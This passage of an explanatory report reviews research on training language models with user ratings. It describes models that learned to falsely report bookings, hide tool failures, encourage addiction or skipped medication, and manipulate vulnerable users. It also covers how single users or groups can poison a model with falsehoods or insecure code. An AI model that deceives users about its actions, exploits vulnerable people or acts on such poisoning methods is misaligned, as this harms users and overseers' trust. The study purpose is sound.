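Before training, r and z are both 0, so every answer has a loss of 0.5. Suppose r later reaches 10 for some answer while z is 2. The loss is then about 0.31 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0.69 if they gave a thumbs-down. Training reduces the loss, so it makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Once r reaches 50, the loss for an approved answer is below 0.01, and making that answer even more likely barely reduces the loss.

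The formula does not account for why the user approved. Williams and colleagues also got similar results with a method that imitates the best-rated conversations, which suggests that the ratings, not KTO, caused the problem.

### What the model learned in four settings

| Setting | What the user asks for | Opening situations | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Help with a problem such as gambling, anger or drug use | 76,800 | Encourage the harmful habit |
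| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | 12,800 | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on risky acts | Whether to try something harmful, such as gambling or skipping medication | 25,600 | Leave out the dangers and encourage the act |
| Political questions | An opinion on a political subject | 12,800 | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

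In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme, even though safety training had made most such answers rare and KTO can reinforce only what the model writes. The researchers suspect that KTO is good at picking up small differences between acceptable answers, such as slightly more encouragement, that lead towards a higher reward.

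In one conversation from the therapy setting, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medicines from work and selling them. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to avoid being noticed. In the political setting, a user asked whether violence was sometimes necessary, and the model praised Stalin. The model was already fairly sycophantic about politics before training, so its behavior changed less in this setting.

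In one example from the advice setting, a simulated transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip one dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The model replied that one dose probably wouldn't make much difference. The patient skipped it, felt wonderful and came back to say so. The researchers had designed the setting so that harmful acts led to good experiences, which could raise later ratings. This is unrealistic as a general rule, but some real harms do take longer to appear than a conversation lasts.

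### A false booking that earned approval

In the booking setting, even sensible users rewarded the wrong answer. One user wanted a table at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The model tried to reserve it and received an error message, which included an instruction not to provide false information. The user could see the model's replies but not the error. After training, the model falsely told the user that it had booked a table for two on Friday, September 13.

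In an invented example, a user might give a 4 to a model that admits it failed to book a restaurant and a 9 to one that falsely reports a booking. The user would lower the 9 to a 1 on arriving at the restaurant, but by then the model has already trained on the 9. With the later rating, the honest model would score higher, 4 to 1. The fault therefore lies in what users can see and when they rate. Carroll makes the same point in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, saying that everyone wants a helpful booking assistant but nobody in the conversation can check what it did.

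Cursor's users usually find out within minutes that code does not run, but a diner may not discover a missing reservation for weeks. The diner would then have to go back to an old conversation to leave a thumbs-down, and might not do so.

The model also learned two subtler tactics. Sometimes it discouraged the booking, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. At other times it asked for more details as if nothing had failed. Neither tactic requires a false statement, so both are harder to detect than an invented reservation.

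The behavior could also spread to other settings. A model trained only to give advice on risky acts lied consistently when the researchers tested it in the booking setting. Developers who train on ratings from one part of a product should therefore test the other parts too.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

Presumably not everyone who seeks help with an addiction wants encouragement to continue, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Susceptible users rewarded the model for endorsing their harmful plans, while the others rewarded honest support. The model also received notes on each user, like the memory some chatbots keep. The notes described susceptible users as dependent on the chatbot's advice and the others as independent.

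When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harm in that group and behaved well with the other 98%. The researchers illustrate this with two nearly identical versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and his wife and wants to control his temper. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the model praised him for recognising the damage and offered to explore the causes. When they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

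An example with invented ratings shows why training favours this.

| How the model behaves | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Harmful with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Harmful only with susceptible users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Targeting susceptible users gives the highest average rating if the model can tell them from other users. With these ratings, a harmful answer gains 6 points with a susceptible user and loses 6 with anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. When 2% of users are susceptible, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among others to make a user more likely than not to be susceptible. A note that someone never questions the chatbot could be such a clue, but one ordinary message seldom would be.

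In further experiments, half the users were susceptible, and the researchers varied the clues to which ones they were. Without any notes, the model still learned to target susceptible users when their opening messages clearly differed from the others'. When the differences were subtle, it struggled to do this in a single reply but succeeded after a second exchange. When the opening messages were identical, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. The model can therefore also harm people who give sensible ratings if it misjudges them.

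In one experiment, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and even then the model learned to harm those who liked red. It did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, perhaps because the mention of gullibility had at first made it more careful. A developer could not prevent targeting just by deleting notes about vulnerability, since other details might reveal the same group.

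The selection of extreme ratings could help explain how 2% of users can have so much influence. For every 160 conversations, the researchers kept ten as thumbs-up. About three of the 160 would be with susceptible users, and if those three received the highest ratings, they would make up 30% of the approved examples.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a blog post about the study, argues that the number of such examples probably matters more than their share. A model can learn about Paris even if far less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If a product has 500 million users, as ChatGPT did in April 2025, even 0.01% of them would be 50,000 people.

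Paid annotators are safer in this respect. The model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among annotators.

### Why average scores and standard tests missed it

In the example above, targeting raises the average rating from 7.90 to 8.02, which a developer would probably welcome as a small improvement. Reading a sample of conversations might not reveal the harm either. If the model harmed susceptible users in 90% of their conversations, only 1.8% of all conversations would be harmful. A reviewer who read 100 at random would have about a one in six chance of finding no harmful ones.

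Williams and colleagues also gave their models three public tests. One measures how much a model's quiz answers change when the user suggests an answer. Another measures whether the model's feedback on a poem, argument or solution becomes kinder when the user claims to like the work. The last measures how often the model completes sentences with toxic text. The scores below are from the 2025 conference version of their paper, and higher scores are worse.

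| Model | Sycophantic quiz answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

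The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original, and the one that gave dangerous advice scored better. The tests contain no notes about a susceptible person, so nothing in them triggers the targeted behaviour. They also contain no failed bookings for a model to conceal.

A better test would send the same message with different user notes and compare the replies, as in Mateo's case. When a reader of the blog post suggested running tests with each user's memory, the researchers answered that this was affordable and would probably catch some of the harm, but not all. But as the red and blue experiment shows, the developer may not know which details to vary. Using a wide range of real user notes would be better than inventing a few vulnerable characters.

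The researchers also asked the trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It occasionally described exploiting a user's weakness, but much more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In an extreme example, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model recommended the drug in 19 of 20 replies, and in one it reasoned that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". A reviewer who looked only for hostile intentions would miss most cases of harmful advice.

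### Why safety data and an AI filter were not enough

One attempted remedy was to add examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets to every round of training. This barely reduced the harm in most settings, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it greatly improved the test scores. In the therapy setting, toxicity fell to 0.04, a third of the original model's score, yet the model still encouraged harmful habits. Training on the safety data had apparently improved its behaviour on requests like those in the tests without changing how it responded to users who rewarded harm. A developer who relied on the tests would have been more confident in a model that was still dangerous.

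The other remedy was an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which removed harmful conversations before the model could train on them as good examples. One version of the judge had a general instruction to look for harm, another had a list of principles, and a third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. In a fourth version, the researchers kept the rejected answers as examples of what not to do. Cursor had fixed its broken tool calls in much the same way, but in this experiment no version was clearly the best. A judge can't recognise manipulation with the certainty that a program can recognise a broken tool call.

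Filtering reduced the harm somewhat in the therapy setting but didn't eliminate it, even though the judge removed most of the openly harmful examples. The researchers think that the model extrapolated from the borderline answers that remained. Suppose the judge allows answers with harm scores of 1 and 2, and users rate them 5 and 7. The model learns that more encouragement earns more approval, and may then write answers with a harm score of 4. The judge discards these answers, but that doesn't make the model less likely to write them.

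In the booking setting, the judge could see the error message and was instructed to treat hiding errors from the user as deceptive. Filtering still did little to reduce the overall problem, but it changed the form of the deception. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried that subtitles would be tiring. The original model mentioned a technical problem. After ordinary training on user ratings, the model invented festival details and a $50 price. After training with the filter, it agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass.

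The later reply is harder to object to because it resembles ordinary advice, but the user still does not learn that the system failed. Carroll compares the process to a game of "whack a mole", because the incentive remains after each tactic is removed. A narrower check might work better for bookings, where the developer could compare the tool's log with the reply and penalise any reply that omits an error, whatever rating the user gave. This would cover all three tactics, but it would not help in the therapy setting, where there is no log of the right answer.

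### How much simulated users can prove

The main objection is that the researchers built the harmful incentives into the experiment. They instructed the simulated susceptible users to reward bad advice, made the booking tool fail every time and gave the model notes that often identified the gullible users. They also trained the model mainly on approval, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined users' ratings with other rewards. The experiment therefore cannot show how often such behaviour would arise in a real product.

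Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show manipulation could arise, and that a small minority of users is enough for it to do so. Some people reward agreement with their own views, judge advice before its consequences appear, or cannot see what the system has done. A few may deliberately reward harmful answers. The reply is convincing for deception about hidden failures, which doesn't require unusual users. For targeting, the reply holds only if the model can also identify the minority and no other reward outweighs their approval.

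Evidence from real people supports part of the argument. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, participants rated a sycophantic AI more highly, and in April 2025 ChatGPT flattered users after OpenAI added thumbs ratings to its training. Neither case showed a model flattering some users and not others. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead paid annotators about factual and programming questions.

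They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This evidence is weaker, because such platforms offer companionship and may attract more vulnerable people.

The experiments covered only short conversations. The researchers tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training became unstable and did not produce much more harm. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective over longer conversations, but they did not test this.

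### Newer models and a more readable remedy

Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion weights, so the problem was not limited to Llama. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) studied targeted sycophancy in a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The simulated users asked about delusional ideas, such as whether new streetlights were there to watch them. Notes from earlier conversations showed whether each user trusted AI uncritically or was sceptical of it. The reward favoured agreement with the trusting half and reasonable answers for the sceptical half. After reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning rarely revealed why it contradicted some users and agreed with others.

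Biddulph and Carroll also tried changing the prompt instead of the weights. A stronger model read a batch of answers with their rewards and rewrote the instructions to earn higher rewards. If the new prompt did better on the same batch, it joined a pool of prompts for further revision. The best prompts again produced targeted sycophancy, but they usually described the strategy in plain language. When another model deleted those instructions, harmful agreement fell and the answers scored better on the reasonable criteria.

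This makes the correction much easier to inspect and undo than a change to billions of weights. But the researchers had told the prompt-rewriting model to look for exploits, because it otherwise tended not to suggest them, and had told the editing model which fault to remove. Prompts also achieved less reward than reinforcement learning in two of the paper's three test settings, so a developer who used only prompts might lose some genuine improvements.

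The method could still help a developer check a reward based on users' ratings before training a model on it. The developer could optimise a prompt for that reward and read the result. If the prompt included an instruction to agree with trusting users, the developer could correct the reward before training.

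## Learning every night from user reactions: when a model improves and when it decays

In the experiments on manipulation, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Other faults build up more slowly. One is drift, a gradual, unintended change in a system's behaviour over repeated rounds of feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small language models through 127 simulated working lives, some lasting a year, to study how the models changed over many rounds.

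The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Such a model could learn from its owner every night without sending any conversations to a company, but nobody would be checking what it learned.

### A day's work and a night's training

Most of the experiments used the smaller model and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day went as follows:

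1. The model attempted 30 shopping requests, with up to 15 steps of searching and clicking for each.
2. A simulated user, who knew whether the purchase was right, reacted to each attempt.
3. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to become lessons.
4. At night, the model trained to imitate the new lessons and some recent ones. This changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original model as it was.
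5. The next morning, the model took an exam of 50 requests that it never trained on. Each purchase scored from 0 to 100 for how well it matched the request, and buying nothing scored 0.

The exam was only a measurement. The model went back to work with its new adapter even if its score had collapsed.

Kongsilp first compared four judges and a model that never trained. The best possible judge uses the true outcome, which a real product would not normally have. The "stated verdict" is what the simulated user meant to convey, read without error.

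| What the judge used | Average exam score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| True outcome | 63 |
| User's stated verdict | 42 |
| Model's own opinion | 27 |
| Model's own opinion after hearing the user | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

Using the stated verdict let in no failures, but it gave at most seven lessons per run because this user praised only perfect purchases. Three of the five runs with this method reached 54 to 61, and the other two stayed below 20.

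Nearly all the improvement came from the model learning to press "Buy Now" before it ran out of steps. Before training, it bought something for only 19% of the exam requests, and its purchases averaged 67 points, so its score was about 0.19 × 67 = 13. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something 99% of the time, but its purchases averaged 63 points, so it was no better at choosing products. The habit is simple enough for a few good examples to teach it or a few bad ones to undo it.

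### When the model judged its own work

After seven days, runs that relied on the model's own judgment did almost as well as runs that used the true outcome, averaging 55 compared with 62. By day 14, every self-judging run scored lower than it had on day 7, whether or not the model had seen the user's reaction.

More time did not help. In a year-long test, five models that judged themselves after hearing the user peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A single run that used the true outcome instead ended at 61. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, including two that froze what the model had learned earlier, but performance declined with all four.

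Between 17% and 47% of the lessons in the self-judging runs were failed attempts, which may explain the decline, but this share did not reliably predict which of those runs did worst. The comparison with the true outcome is also imperfect, because Kongsilp tested the true outcome only without retries. With every other judge, the model got a second try after a rejected attempt and trained on the successful retries.

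Somewhat larger models can decay in a similar way. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model with 7 billion weights when its answer to a problem matched the one it gave most often. On one set of difficult problems, its accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model ended up giving almost the same answer to every problem, which guaranteed that its answers matched.

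Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a 4-billion-weight model judge whether its own answers were correct. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from about 30% to over 90%, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Averaging the judgments of four models did not prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the correct answer to 1% of the problems largely prevented it. These two experiments used reinforcement learning, so the details may differ from Kongsilp's nightly imitation, but they suggest that even a few verified outcomes can help keep a self-judging model accurate.

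### Three versions of a reader

As an alternative to self-judging, Kongsilp trained a separate model with 0.6 billion weights to interpret users' reactions. This rating model sees the request, what the user did next and what the user wrote, but not the agent's work. It then rates the attempt as exactly right, acceptable, in need of a change, wrong or unclear. The agent learns from attempts rated exactly right or acceptable, but not from those rated unclear. The rating model does not change during a run, so it cannot decay along with the model it rates. But it can misinterpret reactions, as the software for extracting complaints from conversations did.

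Version 1 learned from about 45,000 reactions, most of them from real chats that already had satisfaction labels. Its first simulated user was easy to read because it used one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59. But its training data contained few polite expressions of disappointment, and it classified warm thanks after a failed attempt as full approval.

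To fix this in version 2, Kongsilp had a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, label reactions from six public datasets and write 4,728 difficult examples, including sarcasm and reluctant acceptance. The simulated user also became more realistic. When the agent bought nothing, the user gave up about half the time, often politely, and otherwise repeated the request or said nothing.

Two of the five runs with version 2 reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one failed attempt, a shopper wanted men's loafers for under $60 and the agent bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. Version 2 rated the attempt as exactly right, with 92% confidence.

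In version 3, the reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It abstains if the reaction is sarcasm, hesitation, silence or thanks for the effort. It assesses how good the result was only if the verdict is clear.

| User's reaction | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ok, that works" | Exactly right | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| "I guess that'll do" | Exactly right | Unclear | Unclear |
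| "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" | Exactly right | Often approval | Unclear |

On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, version 2 mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, and version 3 mistook 1.0%. An untrained model buys nothing for about 24 of its 30 daily requests, so about 12 users give up. At these rates, version 2 would turn roughly two give-ups into lessons on the first day, while version 3 would turn roughly one into a lesson every eight days.

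This test favours version 3, because Kongsilp designed it after seeing version 2 fail, and its labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's goodbye. Version 3's caution also led it to recognise fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70% for version 2.

After 14 days, four of the five runs with version 3 scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 with the true outcome. The fifth had fallen to 0 after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night.

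Using a larger model to read the reactions would not necessarily solve the problem. Qwen3-32B classified about half of the politely unhappy reactions as approval, although it had written them itself to express dissatisfaction.

### How much damage a wrong lesson does

An agent trained on lessons in which it buys nothing learns to buy nothing. The next day, more users give up politely, and a reader that labels polite replies as approval adds more lessons of the same kind. In the three runs that collapsed with version 2, at least 96% of all lessons were failed attempts.

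Kongsilp compared the share of failures among each run's lessons with the run's exam score on day 14. Across 97 runs, the correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a run with a larger share of failures always scored lower. Excluding the runs judged by the true outcome, it was −0.61. Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has stopped buying can produce only failures, so a collapse also raises the share of failures.

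The first night is better evidence, since every run started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a reader learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never received a lesson. A run with a reader had at most six lessons on the first night, so one mistake could make up much of that night's training.

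Waiting for more lessons before training should reduce this risk. When Kongsilp required five new lessons before each session and gave long and short attempts equal weight, two of five version 2 runs collapsed instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance. Restoring the previous adapter whenever the exam score falls sharply would be a stronger safeguard. Kongsilp did not try this, but it would have caught the first-night collapses the next morning. A developer could supply a small exam with known answers along with the model for this purpose.

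### Why good lessons faded

Kongsilp extended the version 3 runs to 60 days. The four runs that had not collapsed fell from scores of 53–60 on day 14 to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60. They ended no better than the self-judging runs, while the true outcome still gave a score of 62.

Wrong lessons are an unlikely explanation, because only 2% to 10% of the lessons in these four runs were failures. But there were few lessons, because version 3 accepted only 10% to 13% of the successful attempts. That left about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the true outcome.

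Kongsilp leaves the cause open but doubts that a shortage of lessons alone explains the fade, since runs with version 1 had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for 14 days. However, the version 3 runs also did well for 14 days, so this comparison cannot rule out that a shortage takes longer to have an effect.

One possible cause of the decay is too much repetition. The nightly training reuses the latest 150 steps, or about 40 to 50 lessons, so each lesson stays in the training for about two nights when 20 new ones arrive a day, but for about three weeks when only two do. The model might then learn the details of a few dozen purchases so thoroughly that it handles new requests worse. To test whether scarcity matters, Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day. If those runs also decayed, the small number of lessons would be a likely cause. If they did not, the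 next possible causes to examine would be the kinds of attempts that version 3 accepts and the training on retries.

### Customers who gave thanks for failures

The WebShop user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also tested version 3 on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database the customer cannot see. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customer. The agents practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, and their exams also included telecom tasks they had never practised.

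In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it and wrote, "That is all I needed." Version 3 rated the work as exactly right with 99% confidence. This rating matched the customer's reaction, but the customer was mistaken about the flights.

In 80% of the conversations that became lessons, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. The 1.7-billion-weight model's exam score fell from 23% to 4% overall and from 25% to 2% on airline tasks. The smaller model's overall score fell less, from 21% to 15%.

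A user's reaction can only reflect what the user knows. If an agent writes "Your flights are cancelled" both when this is true and when it is false, the customer sees the same message and has no reason to react differently. Interpreting the reactions better or collecting them from more customers would not separate the two cases. The models that lied about failed bookings earned approval because users could not tell that the bookings had failed.

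*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically. When people see only part of what an AI does, training on their feedback maximises how good the work looks to them, given what they believe about the hidden part. The paper proves that if such training leads to worse behaviour than training on the true outcome, the AI must be exaggerating its success, wasting effort on making a good impression, or both.

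One remedy is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot that knew product details they could not see. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged 3.74 out of 5 when participants rated it just after deciding what to buy, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their needs. A second chatbot, trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account, averaged about 3.7 both times. Of the people it helped, 23% regretted their purchase, compared with 64% for the first chatbot. An airline could ask for a rating after the customer has received the refund, or check its database to see whether the refund was issued.

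### How many failures a judge can let through

Before training began, Kongsilp had version 3 read the ends of 292 customer-service conversations and compared its verdicts with the true outcomes.

| Type of task | Successful attempts accepted | Failed attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 50% | 6% |
| Airline | 6% | 30% |

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that, in its model of reinforcement learning, training reduces errors if the judge accepts a larger share of successful attempts than of failed ones, and increases errors if the judge accepts a larger share of failed ones. As long as the share of accepted successes is larger, the judge's mistakes only slow learning down. In the paper's experiments with a programming model, improvement also turned into decline at about the point where the two shares were equal.

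The same reasoning applies to imitation. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at airline tasks and 250 succeed. With the percentages above, the judge accepts 15 successes and 225 failures. Only 6% of the accepted attempts are successes, compared with 25% of all attempts, so training the agent to imitate them makes it worse. In retail, suppose that 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed. The judge accepts 50 successes and 54 failures. About 48% of the accepted attempts are successes, compared with 10% of all attempts, so training should help even though just over half of the accepted attempts are failures.

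*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) supports this more optimistic conclusion. Its tests on three families of models used checkers that accepted too many wrong answers but still favoured right ones, and training did not amplify the errors.

However, the rule describes averages over many attempts. On WebShop, version 2 also recognised real approval much more often than it mistook a polite give-up for success, yet three of its five runs collapsed. When the first night produces only a few lessons, bad luck can outweigh a judge's average accuracy.

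Accurate lessons can also cause drift if they cover the agent's skills unevenly. When the 1.7-billion-weight customer-service agent learned only from true successes, its overall score still fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, which were easier for it than retail ones. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its telecom score fell from 32% to 10%. Kongsilp did only three such runs and did not test an untrained agent over the same period. A developer could try balancing the lessons across skills, but would also have to keep testing skills the agent no longer practises.

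### Would this happen in a large product?

Larger models may judge their own work better, and a product with millions of users would have more than a handful of lessons to learn from on its first night. But politeness would still bias the feedback. Companies such as Cursor also test each new version before releasing it, whereas Kongsilp's models went back into use without such a test.

The simulated users are a bigger source of doubt. Kongsilp chose how often the WebShop user gave up politely, and the number of collapses depends partly on that choice. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. When GPT-4o played the customer, it used polite words in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Real customers may therefore give fewer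 misleading thanks.

But people also considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the database check had marked as failed. Some may have been right, because the check has known faults and can reject a valid solution. Still, people could not see the database, so Kongsilp's finding about customers who cannot check the result probably applies to them too.

Making simulated users more realistic is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one to reveal information gradually and show frustration after errors, it became less polite, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

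A company could compare a reader's verdicts on the company's own customers with the true outcomes in each part of the product before letting any model learn from that reader. Kongsilp made this kind of comparison with the 292 customer-service conversations.

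## Dishonest raters: trolls and planted falsehoods

The simulated customers in Kongsilp's experiments misled the models because they were polite or could not see the result. Other raters give false ratings on purpose. Some are pranksters who want to annoy the company or see what happens, and do not care which answers change. Some belong to a group that flags answers it dislikes, such as accurate ones about a politician it supports. Others are attackers with a specific goal, such as making a chatbot recommend an unsafe product.

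A prankster's ratings are wrong on many subjects, so the account soon looks suspicious. Members of a group may rate honestly on every subject but one, where they may half believe their own flags. An attacker can rate honestly for months and lie about a single obscure fact.

### Pranksters in the training data

Meta's researchers studied trolls around the time they released BlenderBot 3. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small program to recognise unsafe messages, using 200 messages that simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe, about ten per user. When all the users were honest, the program's error rate was 4%. The researchers then replaced half the users with trolls and tried two ways of filtering the labels.

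One method judged each label separately. It trained the program on part of the data, had it predict the remaining labels, and discarded any label that disagreed with the prediction. The other method also looked at each user's record and discarded everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often.

| What the trolls did | No filter | Each label judged alone | User's record added | All trolls removed |
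|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Labelled everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Labelled everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Often labelled at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Sent only difficult unsafe messages, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

When trolls reversed their labels, removing all of those labels would have cut the error from 31% to 8%. The error would not have returned to the original 4%, because only half the data would have remained. A filter that judged only the labels achieved about half of the reduction to 8%, and one that also used the user's record achieved more than four fifths of it. When there were no trolls, the second filter discarded some good labels, which raised the error only slightly, from 4% to 5%.

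Both filters failed against the "gaslight" trolls in the last row. Ju and colleagues suggest that they failed partly because honest users had sent no similar messages with the right label, so the program had nothing to compare the trolls' messages with.

The researchers also tested the idea on 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Software detected the offensive or useless ones more accurately when it considered the sender's other messages. But the test did not cover false ratings, and people who were rude to BlenderBot 3 flagged its replies about as accurately as everyone else.

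### When a group flags what it dislikes

The best public evidence on coordinated flagging comes from Community Notes, which the social network X uses to add corrections to misleading posts. Contributors write the notes, sometimes with AI, and other contributors rate how helpful they are. Research summarised in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) found that contributors disproportionately flag and rate content they disagree with, so many misleading ratings may be sincere.

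Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published software on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, the software published no helpful notes. Other simulated raters marked down only the helpful notes with one political slant. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they blocked every note they targeted and left the rest unaffected. It took between 5% and 19% of raters to block 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how divided the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

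X's software removes raters who agree with its final decisions less than two thirds of the time. In the simulations, this worked when there were few dishonest raters. When they made up about 12% of raters, they began to change the final decisions, and the filter no longer detected them.

Dishonest users are unlikely to make up 12% of everyone who rates a popular chatbot, but they could easily make up that share on one disputed subject. A developer should therefore count flags by subject. In the simulations where 20% of raters coordinated, the share of targeted notes that X's software published fell from about 20% to 1%, while the share for other notes barely changed. A sudden rise in flags on one subject could also mean the model has started making mistakes on it, so someone should read the flagged answers before discarding the flags.

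### How one user could plant a falsehood

Planting a particular falsehood looks harder than suppressing a true answer, because users cannot write the model's answers. Hillel and colleagues at MIT tested whether a single ordinary user could plant one using only prompts and ratings.

The same weights determine a language model's tone and its factual claims, such as whether an animal exists, so training on approval can change either. A model gives some probability to several answers, including false ones. If a user leads it to write a falsehood some of the time and approves only that version, training makes the falsehood more likely for everyone who asks about the subject. The rating does not record that the user was lying or that the conversation was artificial.

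Hillel and colleagues mainly used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Most training sets had 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which were poisoned. To find an upper limit, the researchers first put false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. The model then chose the falsehood on 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers.

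The results were weaker when the attacker could only write prompts and rate the replies.

| What the attacker tried to plant | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 51–65% false, up from 5% | Model kept its original answers |
| False financial news | 81% false, up from 34% | Model kept its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% insecure | 60% insecure |

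Each multiple-choice question had two options, so guessing would be wrong half the time. A result of 51% means the model had lost its preference for the truth, and 65% means it moderately preferred the falsehood. On open-ended questions, which are what people usually ask chatbots, the false facts had no effect even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. With 5,000 of 10,000 poisoned, the model stated the falsehood in 16% of its answers.

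The insecure code, which skipped a check that a website is genuine, is more worrying. After training, the model wrote it in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues think this attack worked better because the model could already produce the insecure pattern, so training only had to make it more likely than a safer one. Programmers also often miss such flaws, so honest users might not flag them.

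A general test would not have revealed the attacks. When the researchers put false answers directly into the model's training data, its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. Its score also stayed at about 60% after the attack through prompts and ratings.

The researchers repeated the animal experiment with DPO, a training method that compares pairs of answers. They call the effect comparable to KTO's, but the DPO figures are much lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

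The study does not show that anyone could do this to ChatGPT or Claude. Companies don't publish how they filter ratings, and Hillel and colleagues could not test those filters. They also trained their models directly on the ratings, whereas Meta put a reward model between the ratings and BlenderBot 3x, and OpenAI combined thumbs ratings with other reward signals. Either step might weaken the attack or just change it.

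### Do honest users dilute the attack?

One dishonest user may matter even among millions of honest ones, although people often argue otherwise. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice questions. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding ordinary ones did little to reduce it.

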